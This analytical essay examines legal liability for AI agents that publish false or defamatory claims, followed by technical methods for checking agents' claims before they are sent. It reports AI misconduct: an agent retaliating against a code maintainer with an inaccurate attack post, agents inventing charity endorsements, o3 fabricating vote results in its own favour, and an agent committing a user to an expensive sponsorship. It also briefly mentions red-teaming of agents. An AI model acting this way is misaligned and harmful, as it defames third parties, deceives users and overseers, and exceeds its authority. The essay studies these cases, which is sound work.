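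The harder question is whether the deployer should have foreseen an attack like this one. Blycha and colleagues point out that courts usually ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it happened. They cite *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), in which workmen left paraffin lamps around an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, and an unexpected explosion burned him. The House of Lords held the workmen's employer liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even if an explosion was not.

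The deployer could not have predicted an essay about Shambaugh's insecurities, but could more easily have foreseen a hostile and inaccurate post about somebody. According to the deployer's statement on The Shamblog, the agent was to blog frequently and "document engagement on GitHub". Its job therefore included writing about its dealings with other people, and maintainers often reject proposed changes. The agent's character file included instructions to "push back when necessary" and "call things out", and the deployer had told it to respond without asking, which removed the obvious check.

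Other lines in the file, such as its preference for "charm over cruelty", support the deployer. If the agent wrote the most combative lines itself, that would help the deployer less than it seems. The agent had instructions in the file to notify the user of any change, so the deployer either ignored a notice or was relying on an agent to report changes to its own character. The deployer could also easily have checked the file from time to time.

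#### The missing review

A defendant is careless if a reasonable person would have taken a precaution that the defendant left out. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in which the defendant is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Reading a post of 1,100 words takes about five minutes. If those minutes were worth $5 and a defamatory post would cause a loss of $10,000, the deployer should have read each post if the chance of such harm was above 1 in 2,000. These figures are only illustrative, and courts rarely calculate like this, but even a small risk can justify a precaution that costs so little.

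Keeping a private log would have been an even easier precaution. It would have let the deployer follow the agent's work just as well as a public blog, without defaming anyone. The deployer also ran the agent on an isolated machine to protect their own data, which suggests that they had considered the harm it might do, at least to themselves.

The taskforce's approach in England would raise similar questions. According to Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI*, foreseeability depends on the system's capabilities and limitations, its level of autonomy, and the supervision it received or should have received. MJ Rathbun could research a person and publish an essay within hours, while its supervisor sent messages of five to ten words.

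Shambaugh would still have to show that the missing review caused his injury. The test is what would have happened if the deployer had taken reasonable care, which includes checking a personal attack before approving it. The deployer might point out that they told the agent at other times to "respond how you want", and argue that they would have skimmed the post and let it through, but that shouldn't be a defence under this test. Causation is harder to prove for damages, because much of the post's audience arrived after the story spread on Hacker News, and many of those readers saw it as a story about a badly behaved AI. Shambaugh would need evidence that people believed the false claims and thought less of him.

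#### After the deployer found out

The deployer left the post online, which matters more than leaving the agent running for six days. The six days look bad but apparently did Shambaugh little further harm. Under a rule that American courts developed for things such as graffiti on a tavern wall, a person may be liable for unreasonably failing to remove a defamatory statement that they know is on property they control. It is less certain how the rule applies to websites. The deployer could probably have removed the post, since they were able to publish their own statement on the same site.

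#### The best defence

The deployer's best defence is that they could not have foreseen the harm, because nothing like it had happened before. They had set up a coding agent with a fairly tame character file, used models from established companies, and told it to behave decently. Shambaugh himself calls the incident the first of its kind. AB 316 would still allow a defence based on foreseeability.

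A deployer could reasonably argue that the attack's motive was unforeseeable, because few people in early 2026 would have expected a coding agent to retaliate against a critic. That argument is much weaker for the false facts in the post. By then, it was common knowledge that language models make things up, and Tekofsky had described how the AI Village agents put made-up claims into messages to real people. An agent that published posts about its dealings with programmers, without anyone reading them first, was likely to get something wrong about one of them sooner or later, whether the post was hostile or friendly. A jury could therefore find the deployer careless without deciding that the deployer should have expected an attack.

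The deployer's account of events is the version that helps them most. If the deployer ordered or approved the attack, the words would be the deployer's own, and their knowledge might amount to actual malice. The deployer avoids that accusation by saying the agent acted autonomously, but in doing so admits that nobody was supervising what it published.

### Delaware's proposal for companies run by AI

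The deployer could face less risk if the agent belonged to a separate company with its own money. In July 2026, Delaware officials presented a plan for an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, a legal entity that an AI agent would manage day to day. The AIC, not the agent, would be the legal person. It would have one owner, called the member, and could own property, make contracts and be sued.

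Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that banning companies without human managers would only push them offshore, while a legal identity gives injured people a defined entity to bring claims against. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* notes that Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, would run the scheme and that Nay founded the company building it. The proposal is not yet law. Spotlight Delaware, a local news site, expects legislators to introduce a bill in 2027.

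The draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would limit AICs to a supervised trial lasting 30 months. It would change a claimant's position in several ways:

| Question | Ordinary deployer | AIC under the draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| Whom can the claimant sue? | The deployer, if the claimant can find them | The AIC, through a registered representative in Delaware; its filings also name the member |
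| Whose knowledge counts? | That of the people responsible | The agent's: the law presumes that the AIC knows whatever the agent has stored or can derive |
| What records exist? | Whatever the deployer kept | A signed record of every action, which the member must keep for at least two years after the trial |
| Whose money is available? | The deployer's | The AIC's, and the member's in some circumstances |

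The presumption of knowledge would solve a problem that existing law handles badly, because nobody would have to find a dishonest person. If an AIC's agent had told charities that Heifer had adopted its tool while the agent's own notes recorded Heifer's refusal, the law would presume that the AIC knew the truth. Under the draft, the law would also presume that the agent intended the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its acts. However, a public figure could probably not prove actual malice with these presumptions alone, because the Constitution requires clear and convincing evidence. The presumption of knowledge may also be too broad, since a model might be able to "derive" a huge number of facts from its training, including many that had no influence on the email it wrote.

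#### How far the owner's protection would go

In return, the draft would protect the member from both attribution and vicarious liability if the AIC had enough capital when it made the false claim. The claimant could not then hold the member liable under agency law or merely because the AIC was the member's instrument. The member would lose this protection by using the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or by allowing it to do business that the member should have known was outside its stated purpose. Wilful violations include conduct that the member should have known was of a kind the law prohibits.

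Negligence claims against a member could survive, because the draft says that membership does not prevent other laws from imposing liability for a person's own conduct. Giving the agent a combative character file and telling it never to ask for approval would be the member's own conduct. According to Jenkins (2026), a post on a blog for corporate lawyers, the law professor Ann Lipton doubts that the AIC would provide the promised protection. Jenkins instead asks why anyone would want to shield the owners of such companies at all.

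The capital rules cast further doubt on the protection. An AIC's assets must exceed its liabilities plus a minimum amount that the Secretary of State will set. Suppose the minimum is $100,000, the AIC has $150,000 and no debts, and Firm X wins $400,000 in damages. The AIC would then need more than $500,000. The draft requires the member to make up any shortfall and lets creditors enforce this duty, so Firm X could apparently make the member contribute over $350,000. But under another provision, the member is not liable for the AIC's debts, even indirectly, merely for being its member. Legislators would need to settle which rule prevails, because this determines whether Firm X receives $150,000 or the full $400,000.

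The draft also gives less attention to named third parties than to the AIC's business partners. Before dealing with another company, the AIC must disclose who owns it, that the state does not endorse it and where to complain. Firm X would receive none of this information if the agent only named it in an email to a clinic. The only provision aimed at parties in Firm X's position requires applicants to describe the risks to the public and to anyone who does not deal with the AIC.

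## The responsibility of the companies that build the model and the software

A claim against the deployer is of little use if nobody can find them, as with MJ Rathbun, or if they are a small business that could not pay a large award. The claimant may then sue the developers, who are usually easier to find and sometimes very rich. Walters and Starbuck each sued a company that had both trained the model and run the chatbot. But an agent's model and software often come from different companies, and each can say that the harm came from a part it did not control.

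### What each supplier can see and change

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty researchers tried to make OpenClaw agents misbehave. The companies that supplied the models had shaped the agents' behaviour through training and built-in restrictions, and the agents' owners shaped it further through instruction files, tool permissions and settings. Two of the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model, which Anthropic keeps and customers send requests to. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) can be downloaded, so others can run it without its developer.

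A company that hosts a model can examine the requests it receives. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a group of accounts, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to write social media posts against American data centres. OpenAI could tell that the users wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese while posing as Americans, and it banned them. A host would find it much harder to act on a claim such as "Firm X is our partner", because the sentence looks the same whether or not it is true.

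| Supplier | What it can usually see | What it can change once the agent is running |
|---|---|---|
| Company that hosts the model | Requests to the model and the replies | Filters, refusals, the model itself, the customer's access |
| Developer of downloadable weights | Nothing | Nothing, though it can release a new version |
| Company that hosts the agent software | The agent's messages and tool calls | Tools and approval settings for every customer |
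| Maker of agent software that the deployer installs | Nothing, unless the software reports back | Default settings, if the deployer installs an update |

The developers of downloadable weights and the makers of installed software such as OpenClaw can't see the emails an agent sends, so they can't be careless for failing to stop one. A claim against them has to be about the design they released.

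### The product-liability argument

Brown, in *Bots Behaving Badly*, a 2023 article, starts from the difficulty of finding the mental state that defamation law requires in a chatbot or its developers. Brown suggests using product liability instead, either as a separate claim or as a way to judge fault within a defamation claim. Applied to agents, the argument has four premises:

1. The model or the agent software is a product.
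2. Letting it publish unchecked claims about real people and organisations is a design defect.
3. A safer design was feasible.
4. The defect caused the claimant's harm.

#### Is it a product?

The American Law Institute's restatement of product liability law defines a product as tangible property distributed commercially. Berbari and Laws explain that courts have historically treated software as a service or as information.

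In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother blamed a companion chatbot for her son's suicide, and a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* (2025), the judge considered the app a product if the defect arose from its design, but not if it arose from the ideas or expressions in it. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) cite a similar distinction in litigation over social media addiction, where a court compared the platforms' functions to tangible property. The parties settled *Garcia*, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling.

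For agents, this distinction favours a claim against the maker of the agent software, because sending an email without asking anyone is a function of the software. A claim against the model's developer is harder because it is about the words. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, observe that courts had not applied product liability to pure speech. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), for example, a publisher was not liable for an encyclopedia that showed a deadly mushroom as edible. The only exception they found was for aeronautical charts. But a court might refuse to separate the sending of an email from its wording, because an unreviewed email does harm only through what it says.

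The definition's requirement of commercial distribution could protect volunteers who give their software away.

#### Is unchecked publishing a defect?

Under the Restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. Although lawyers call product liability strict, this test is close to negligence. A Jotwell review lists examples of possible defects from Brown's article: training on data full of falsehoods, prioritising sensational content over accurate content, doing nothing to reduce hallucinations, and failing to test the system. The Volokh Conspiracy cites a California case, *Gonzalez v. Autoliv* (2007), in which a manufacturer's failure to consider a type of injury was evidence of a defective design. A claimant would therefore want to know whether the developer tested how often its agent invents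 business partners.

The developer can reply that customers buy agents because they work unattended, and that the deployer decides how far to trust them. For *Agents of Chaos*, researchers deliberately gave their agents unrestricted access to tools. Henderson and colleagues think that the more a user modifies a system or steers it with elaborate prompts, the more sense it makes to hold the user liable.

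But many deployers do neither. Henderson and colleagues compare several prompts about an imaginary person, Brian Lee. Someone who asks for a story about a robbery by Lee knows that the result is fiction, and is responsible if they pass it on as fact. The question "What can you tell me about Brian Lee?" does not invite a falsehood, and neither does the instruction "Find us new customers". The case for a defect is therefore strongest when an ordinary instruction and the default settings are enough to produce a claim about Firm X that nobody has read.

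#### Was a safer design feasible?

Yao notes that the coding agents Claude Code and Codex can already require approval before they run commands or use the network. False statements are harder to catch, however, and Henderson and colleagues stress that no technical fix is perfect.

They also worry about what developers would do to avoid liability. A model trained to say only positive things about people, or nothing, might fail to teach a student about historical crimes or to warn someone about a sexual predator. This training would not have protected Heifer either, since the false claims about the charity were all positive. A claimant would do better to propose something narrower, such as software that holds any email announcing a partnership until the deployer confirms it.

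Under ordinary American rules, the claimant normally has to identify the better design. The AI LEAD Act, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, would move much of that burden to developers, according to Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*. The advocacy group doubts the bill is necessary, because existing product liability law may already cover harm from AI.

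#### Did the defect cause the harm?

The lack of an approval step makes no difference if the deployer would have approved the message anyway. MJ Rathbun's deployer might have approved everything, which would help the developer, though it would not excuse the deployer. The owner of the appointment company would be a much better witness for Firm X, because they would have recognised at once that the partnership was false.

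The developer can also argue that the deployer's conduct was a superseding cause, a later act that relieves an earlier party of responsibility. Henderson and colleagues think this argument could succeed when someone deliberately gets around a system's safeguards, although a court hearing a negligence claim could still consider whether the developer should have guarded against that.

#### Reputation and purely economic loss

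Lawfare explains that American product liability, like the English form, normally covers physical injury or property damage. Under the economic loss rule, a claimant who has lost only money usually cannot bring a product liability claim. One reason for the rule is that buyers can protect themselves by contract. Another is that a single error can cost many strangers money, and without the rule the defendant would face almost unlimited claims.

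Brown does not consider the rule an obstacle, although the Jotwell review warns that some readers may be unconvinced. Firm X can argue that it never had a contract in which to protect itself, and that the law has always compensated people for damaged reputations. But that compensation came through defamation law, so the developer will answer that Firm X should bring a defamation claim and accept its rules on fault. The clinic has a weaker case because it lost only money and could have negotiated a warranty from the deployer.

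In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan would rely mainly on negligence instead of product liability. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts extend a developer's duty of care to economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. If courts did so, the duty might cover an agent that invents an endorsement to win a sale, since a salesperson who knowingly did the same would be committing fraud. Ramakrishnan also warns that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks.

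#### Free speech

In the United States, a claimant can't avoid the constitutional rules on speech by giving the claim another name. The Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI?* points out that *New York Times v. Sullivan* treated a civil damages award as an exercise of state power. In *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court required a well-known preacher to prove actual malice even though he was suing for emotional distress. A celebrity who sued over an AI's accusation as a product defect would probably have to prove actual malice too.

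According to AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability*, the claimant in *Garcia* tried to avoid this scrutiny by complaining about design choices. The judge was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that a language model's output is speech. *The Listener's First Amendment*, an article on chatbot litigation, attributes this to the timing and does not treat it as a ruling on whether such output is speech. In her Jotwell review, Margot Kaminski sees a further difficulty in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), which required proof of recklessness before a state could punish threats. She hopes Brown's approach will survive that decision but is not sure.

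Private claimants have an easier case, because they usually need to prove only negligence. This makes Brown's second suggestion, which resembles Volokh's negligence theory, the better one. In an ordinary defamation claim over an accusation of fraud, Firm X would not have to show that software is a product or overcome the economic loss rule. The Engelberg Center's *ChatGPT Might Tell the World You're a Criminal. Can You Sue?* suggests that failing to monitor a model's output after release could also show negligence, which would matter most for companies that host their models.

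### Judging the design instead of the state of mind

Henderson and colleagues describe a perverse incentive in current law. A company that studies and corrects its model's errors creates evidence that it knew about them, so it can be safer not to look. They would therefore abolish the state-of-mind requirement for AI-generated defamation and hold a company liable only if it had not used standard practices to reduce false speech. Following those practices would give the company a safe harbour, meaning guaranteed protection from liability.

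The Supreme Court would have to accept this change for public figures. Henderson and colleagues argue that the constitutional limits fit AI poorly because software has no state of mind. But the defendant would be a company, and its employees do have states of mind.

The proposal also depends on who decides what counts as standard practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a radio would have warned them about. Few tugs carried radios, but Learned Hand held the owners responsible because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. A safe harbour would keep this check on industry practice if a regulator or an independent body wrote its rules, but not if it were based on whatever AI companies usually do.

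### Yao's rules for people who work for others

Yao uses a real incident to show how responsibility could move from the person who instructs an agent to the company that built it. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent agreed overnight to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman could not pay that and eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

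Under the control test, a business that controls how someone works is their employer and is vicariously liable for their wrongs, but a business that only specifies the result has hired an independent contractor and is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. Heyneman specified a result and the agent chose the method, so Yao compares the agent to a contractor. Liability should then fall on the company that supplied an agent able to make such commitments unchecked, although Heyneman would share the blame if he had knowingly given it authority to spend.

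Yao applies a different rule when an agent abandons its task, based on the doctrine of "frolic and detour". An employer remains liable for an accident if a delivery driver makes a detour for lunch, but not if the driver is on a frolic, pursuing their own ends, such as driving to another city to see a friend. Yao says an agent that substitutes a new goal for its user's is on a "computational frolic". Under this approach, the user is no longer vicariously liable, and the developer is strictly liable for a product that could drift so far without checking.

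A court would decide between the two by checking the agent's log for steps that connect the user's goal to the harmful act. By that test, few invented endorsements are frolics. The Heifer emails, for example, were an unauthorised way of pursuing the goal the agents had. It is less clear whether MJ Rathbun's attack was a frolic. Yao thinks the agent moved towards one when it wrote the post, but the attack could also have been a way to get its code accepted.

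#### The contractor nobody can sue

A human contractor who defames a company is personally liable, and so is an employed driver who injures someone while on a detour for their own purposes (a "frolic"). If the law excuses the client or employer, the victim can still sue the contractor or driver, but an AI agent is software and cannot be sued.

Yao would hold the developer liable in the owner's place, but the developer pays only if the claim against it succeeds. Suppose the owner's agent sends a clinic an email falsely saying that Firm X defrauds dentists. The control test would excuse the owner, who only asked the agent to find customers. If a court then held that the economic loss rule barred the product claim against the developer, Firm X would recover nothing, even though both the owner and the developer could have prevented the email.

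The control test is also a poor way to decide who is liable for statements. Under American agency law, a client can be liable for a contractor's defamatory or misleading statement if readers reasonably believe that the contractor speaks for the client. A clinic that received an email from the company's own account would believe that the sender spoke for the company. A deployer who gives vague instructions and never checks the results has less control, so the test would reward behaviour that makes false claims more likely.

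Yao's qualifications reduce this problem. A deployer who knowingly grants wide autonomy or ignores warning signs can share the fault, and a developer can't treat the setting "send replies autonomously" as permission for the agent to invent accusations. With these qualifications, the framework works better as a way to divide damages between a deployer and a developer who are both liable to Firm X than as a reason to release either from liability. Yao acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the framework against court decisions and that it deals mainly with American law.

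### The European directive

The European Union's Directive 2024/2853 treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether customers install it or use it online. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The claimant does not have to prove fault, and a court can presume a defect or its effect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity, so the exemption could cover a volunteer project but not a company that sells a service built on one.

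However, the Directive compensates only natural persons, and only for certain kinds of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, except property used exclusively for professional purposes;
- loss or corruption of data that is not used for professional purposes.

Harm to reputation is not on the list, and according to the Directive's preamble, purely economic loss does not by itself create liability. Firm X is therefore excluded both because it is a company and because of the kind of harm it suffered. The same applies to the clinic.

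A person in Shambaugh's situation might have a claim if an agent's attack caused a diagnosed psychological illness, but the preamble also states that information is not a product. In *VI v Krone* (2021), decided under the previous directive, a newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic skin reaction. The Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A claimant could try to distinguish an agent from the newspaper by arguing that the defect is publishing without a check, as in *Garcia*.

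The Directive leaves national defamation and unfair competition law in place. For most victims of a false claim, rulings like the one in Munich will be more useful than the Directive.

### Contracts between developer and deployer

Developers use contracts to pass risk to deployers. Their usage policies typically prohibit deception and impersonation. If a deployer breaks the policy, a company that hosts the model can close the account and will argue that the deployer caused the harm. Enforcement is imperfect. The users in OpenAI's report, for example, had used VPNs to get around its ban on access from China. A licence for downloadable weights can contain the same prohibitions, but the developer cannot cut off a copy that someone has already downloaded.

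Contracts may also contain indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's legal costs and damages. Model companies often promise business customers protection against copyright claims over the model's output. This offers the appointment company's owner little protection, because such a promise does not cover defamation, and some contracts exclude trademark claims over output used in trade. Customers often promise to cover claims that arise from their own use of the model. Open-source licences usually supply the software "as is" and disclaim all liability.

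Firm X has not agreed to any of these terms, so it can still sue the developer. If Firm X wins, the developer can demand repayment from the owner under the indemnity, but will recover nothing if the owner has no money.

### Several models behind one agent

MJ Rathbun's deployer switched between models from several companies, so Shambaugh would first have to find out which model wrote the attack. One model might have researched him and another might have turned its notes into a post without being able to detect which notes were hallucinations.

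The switching may not hide which model published the post. According to Shapira and colleagues, OpenClaw adds the agent's instruction files to the model's input at every turn. Any company hosting one of the models would therefore have received the character file, and the company whose model issued the command to publish would probably have received the post as well. If that company kept records, they could identify the model even if no employee had ever read them.

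If the records were gone, Shambaugh might cite *Summers v. Tice* (1948). Two hunters had carelessly fired towards a third, who could not prove whose shot hit him, and California's Supreme Court required each shooter to prove that the shot was not his. Because both shooters had been careless, Shambaugh would have to show that every model company he sued had been careless too, including those whose models had only fixed bugs.

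Shambaugh would not have this problem with the agent software, because OpenClaw ran throughout, whichever model was connected to it. But its makers would have other defences, because they give the program away, their documentation refers anyone who needs firm limits to the approval settings, and this deployer had told the agent not to ask. On those facts, the deployer remains the better defendant, if Shambaugh can identify the deployer.

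## Checking an agent's claims before they are published

A lawsuit over an invented claim often depends on whether somebody could have stopped the claim. The owner of the appointment company could have stopped "Firm X is our partner" by reading one line, but having to read all 10,000 emails would defeat the purpose of using an agent. Software can do part of the reading, and it works well when the deployer already has records that settle a claim, but much less well when it has to determine whether a claim is true without them.

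### From draft to decision

The deployer can put a check between the model's tool call and the software that carries it out, where the model can't skip it:

1. Intercept the tool call that would send or publish the text.
2. Extract the factual claims and reword each one so that it makes sense on its own.
3. Identify the real person or organisation that each claim concerns.
4. Look for evidence in sources that the agent did not write.
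5. Label each claim supported, contradicted or unverified.
6. Send the message if every claim is supported. Otherwise, rewrite it and check it again, or hold it for a person.

The check has to cover every way an agent can send or publish text. An agent with a web browser can log in to webmail and send a message from there, which a check attached only to the email tool would miss.

Suppose the draft email says, "Firm X has made dental chairs since 1962, and it is our partner." A trade directory might support the first claim, but nothing supports the second, so the software should hold the email even though the first is right.

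*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) traces this approach to FActScore, a 2023 method for measuring the accuracy of long answers. FActScore splits an answer into short statements, compares each with a reference source, and reports the share that the source supports. That share is useful for comparing models but a poor basis for deciding whether to send an email, because an email with nine true statements and one invented endorsement would score 90 per cent.

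The "unverified" label stops most invented claims. Few web pages deny a partnership that never existed, so a check that held back only contradicted claims would let nearly all invented ones through. Unverified claims are also common. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, collected 1,913 claims that language models had made in answer to questions about misleading Japanese social media posts. Professional annotators could neither confirm nor refute 29 per cent of the claims, although they had an average of more than nine web pages per claim to consult.

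A model may fill such gaps with a guess. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that well-known names can bias a model's judgement when the text provides no evidence. A checker might therefore judge it plausible that a famous charity had tested a piece of software, which is the assumption the agent's claim was meant to encourage in readers.

### Why the named organisation has to confirm a relationship

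A web search is weak evidence for a claim such as "Firm X is our partner". If the agent has already posted the claim on the company's website, the search may return that post and copies of it on other sites, and the checker may count them as separate sources.

Limiting the search to reliable sites only partly solves this. Niwa and colleagues accepted evidence only from a fixed list of domains that an outside institution had vetted, such as those of government bodies, newspapers and registered companies. That rule is sensible for public facts, but the appointment company is also a registered company, so its website could qualify. The check needs to exclude every source the deployer controls and any source that repeats the deployer's material.

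Firm X's website may not settle the matter either, since companies don't list every partner. The best evidence is a signed agreement, or a written message from someone at Firm X with the authority to approve the wording. The deployer should get the contact details from somewhere other than the agent, because the AI Village agents made up most of the addresses they wrote to. If Firm X doesn't answer, the claim stays unverified.

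Instead of writing to Firm X before every email, the deployer can keep a short list of confirmed relationships, with the approved wording and an expiry date for each, and have the software hold any relationship claim that isn't on it. The list needs the approved wording because permission to write "Firm X is sponsoring our conference" does not cover "Firm X recommends our software", and it needs expiry dates because partnerships end. Niwa and colleagues similarly date each of their labels because the answers to 46 per cent of their questions could change over time.

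A person accused of fraud will probably deny it whether or not it is true, so their answer alone can't settle the claim, although they may point to a document that does. Before an agent publishes an accusation, the check should require a court record or equally direct evidence, and a person should read the text.

### The Heifer emails under this procedure

The false claims about Heifer International would have been easy to catch, because the agents' mailboxes held the best evidence. The table shows the labels for four claims that Tekofsky found in the emails.

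| Claim | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Heifer is deploying the tool globally | Heifer declined it in two separate replies | Contradicted |
| Heifer tested how quickly the pages loaded | Another agent, o3, ran that test | Contradicted |
| Heifer validated the tool | Heifer said only that it could not accept the request and that selection was complex | Unverified |
| Heifer highlighted the tool's potential for addiction recovery programmes | None | Unverified |

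The stored rejection should have stopped Opus 4.1's email at the fourth step. Even a simple program that read only the agent's notes would have found that Heifer's refusal conflicted with Sonnet 4.5's claim of validation, which is reason enough to hold a message. The program could then have opened Heifer's reply. The charity's own words should outrank any agent's summary of them, and Sonnet 4.5's announcement in the group chat should not count as evidence.

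Removing the sentence about Heifer would also have been simple, and the email would still have offered a charity a free tool. But somebody would have had to correct the notes as well, or the same claim would have turned up in the next draft.

An agent can check claims this way if it goes to the original record. During an earlier project in the AI Village, o3 was leading the group, and viewers encouraged the agents to hold a public vote on whether o3 should stay on as leader. When asked for the results, o3 made them up in its own favour. According to Tekofsky, Sonnet 3.7 looked at the actual count and found that 9 of the 13 votes were against o3. Sonnet 3.7 later invented testimonials from teachers, so it probably got the count right more because it had a number to look up and nothing to promote than because of its character.

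### Finding the claims and the people they concern

Software now extracts claims quite faithfully. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) describes a hand check of 410 extracted claims. One misstated the original text, and another 13 were accurate but made no sense without the sentences around them.

Missing a claim is the more serious error, because a missed claim is published unchecked. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) tested their extraction method, Claimify, on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot. The original text supported 99 per cent of the extracted claims, but the claims covered only 87.6 per cent of the checkable details. Another method, VeriScore, did equally well on support but covered only 56 per cent of the details. A deployer who checked only whether the text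 supported the extracted claims would rate the two methods equally.

Claimify also skips any sentence whose meaning it can't settle from the context. That is reasonable when grading an answer, but before publication, an ambiguous sentence about a real person is a reason to hold the message.

Shortening a claim can make it unclear who or what the claim is about. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence calling Miller the architect of President Trump's immigration policies. If claim-extraction software reduces this to "Miller has been described as an architect", a search may find a John Miller who designs buildings, and the checker will mark the claim as supported. They tested for this problem by adding the missing context to each claim and checking whether the evidence still led to the same verdict. It did for about 80 per cent of the claims extracted by Claimify, their own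 software.

Keeping all the context causes a different problem. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence stating France's population in 2026, excluding its overseas departments. Splitting the sentence too finely separates the number from its date, but if the software keeps the sentence whole, one wrong detail makes the entire claim false. TriQua therefore stores a core statement with separate qualifiers and marks the part that is wrong. On 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, its scores had correlations of about 0.9 with human ratings. Marking the wrong part would help with the email about loading speeds, because the test was real and only the claim about who ran it was false.

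The software also has to detect which words are names. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) shows that models miss human names that look like something else. If the software misses a person's name, the later steps don't protect that person.

A language model can recognise a name and still confuse the person with someone similar. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested models with descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, plus one fact that ruled out one of them. Across 2,925 questions, the models, which had no web access, chose the wrong scientist between 2.5 and 37 per cent of the time. Many of them answered correctly when asked about the deciding fact alone, so they knew it but failed to use it.

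A checker should therefore compare records, such as a company's registration number, address and website, instead of relying on a model's memory. The Munich publisher's dispute with Google began when one business was confused with others.

### How often the verdict is wrong

A model can misjudge a claim even when it has the right evidence. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) gave 13 models documents and statements from 14 existing tests and asked whether each document supported the statement. Without examples in the prompt, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 86 out of 100 on a measure that gives equal weight to supported and unsupported statements. Most of the models improved when the prompt included a few solved examples, which a deployer can easily add.

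Seo and colleagues found that about 16 per cent of the items in these tests were ambiguous or had the wrong label, including cases where the document gave a person's surname and the statement gave the full name. Human checkers needed about four minutes per item, and at first two of them agreed only 52 per cent of the time. The items they checked were unusually hard, chosen because models had disagreed with the original label, so people should agree more often when checking an ordinary sales email.

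The more recent test by Niwa and colleagues was harder. Six models received the page the annotators had used and labelled each claim. The four best, which included GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5, were right about 74 per cent of the time overall, but only 67 to 71 per cent of the time on claims that directly answered the user's question. Neither GPT-5.1 nor Sonnet 5 was clearly better than the best small Japanese models. Misleading posts about medicine and nuclear energy are difficult to check, so a checker may fail less often on business emails than these figures suggest.

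They also found that a small model called LLM-jp-4 labelled 54 per cent of claims as supported when it was given each claim with the passage that decided it. When it was also given the original question and the whole answer, the share rose to 93 per cent, although it was instructed to judge only the claim. The other small models were similarly affected, while the two commercial ones changed much less. It is safer for a deployer to give the checker only the claim and the evidence, without the question or the rest of the answer.

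The more names a message contains, the more likely a checker is to raise a false alarm. Suppose a checker wrongly flags 15.8 per cent of real names, as one web-searching checker did in a 2025 experiment. If its mistakes are independent, an accurate email that mentions five real names has a 58 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

### Warning signs inside the model

That experiment was part of an attempt to detect invented details without a web search. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity as it writes. They had several models write long, detailed answers, and had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and label each name, date and citation as real or unsupported. The probes learned to predict those labels from the internal activity alone.

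The usual measure of such a detector is AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen invention a higher score than a randomly chosen real item. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, a simple probe scored 0.87, and a version that also slightly adjusted the model scored 0.90. An older method, which has the model answer several times and measures how much the meanings differ, scored 0.71. When Obeso and colleagues set the better probe to wrongly flag 10 per cent of real items, it caught about 70 per cent of the invented ones.

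The labels behind these figures were imperfect. In a separate test, the web-searching model caught 80.6 per cent of 904 errors the researchers had planted. It also wrongly flagged 15.8 per cent of unchanged items, which is the rate used in the calculation above.

The method has a more basic limit with relationship claims. When an agent falsely claims that "Firm X is our partner", both companies exist and only the connection between them is invented. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't reliably identify errors of this kind. It is better suited to detecting invented names, such as that of a made-up dentist in a testimonial.

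The Heifer emails are an even harder case, since they contradicted information the model had been given. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods and found that many impressive earlier results came from flawed tests. In four of its six collections of test questions, the prompt contained the correct answer. On one of these, a program that only compared the wording of the answers, with no access to the model, scored 0.98. The methods were also tested on RAGTruth, a collection in which models write from supplied documents and human experts mark whatever the documents don't support. All 22 scored between 0.43 and 0.57, no better than guessing, so a deployer would do better to compare the draft with the notes directly.

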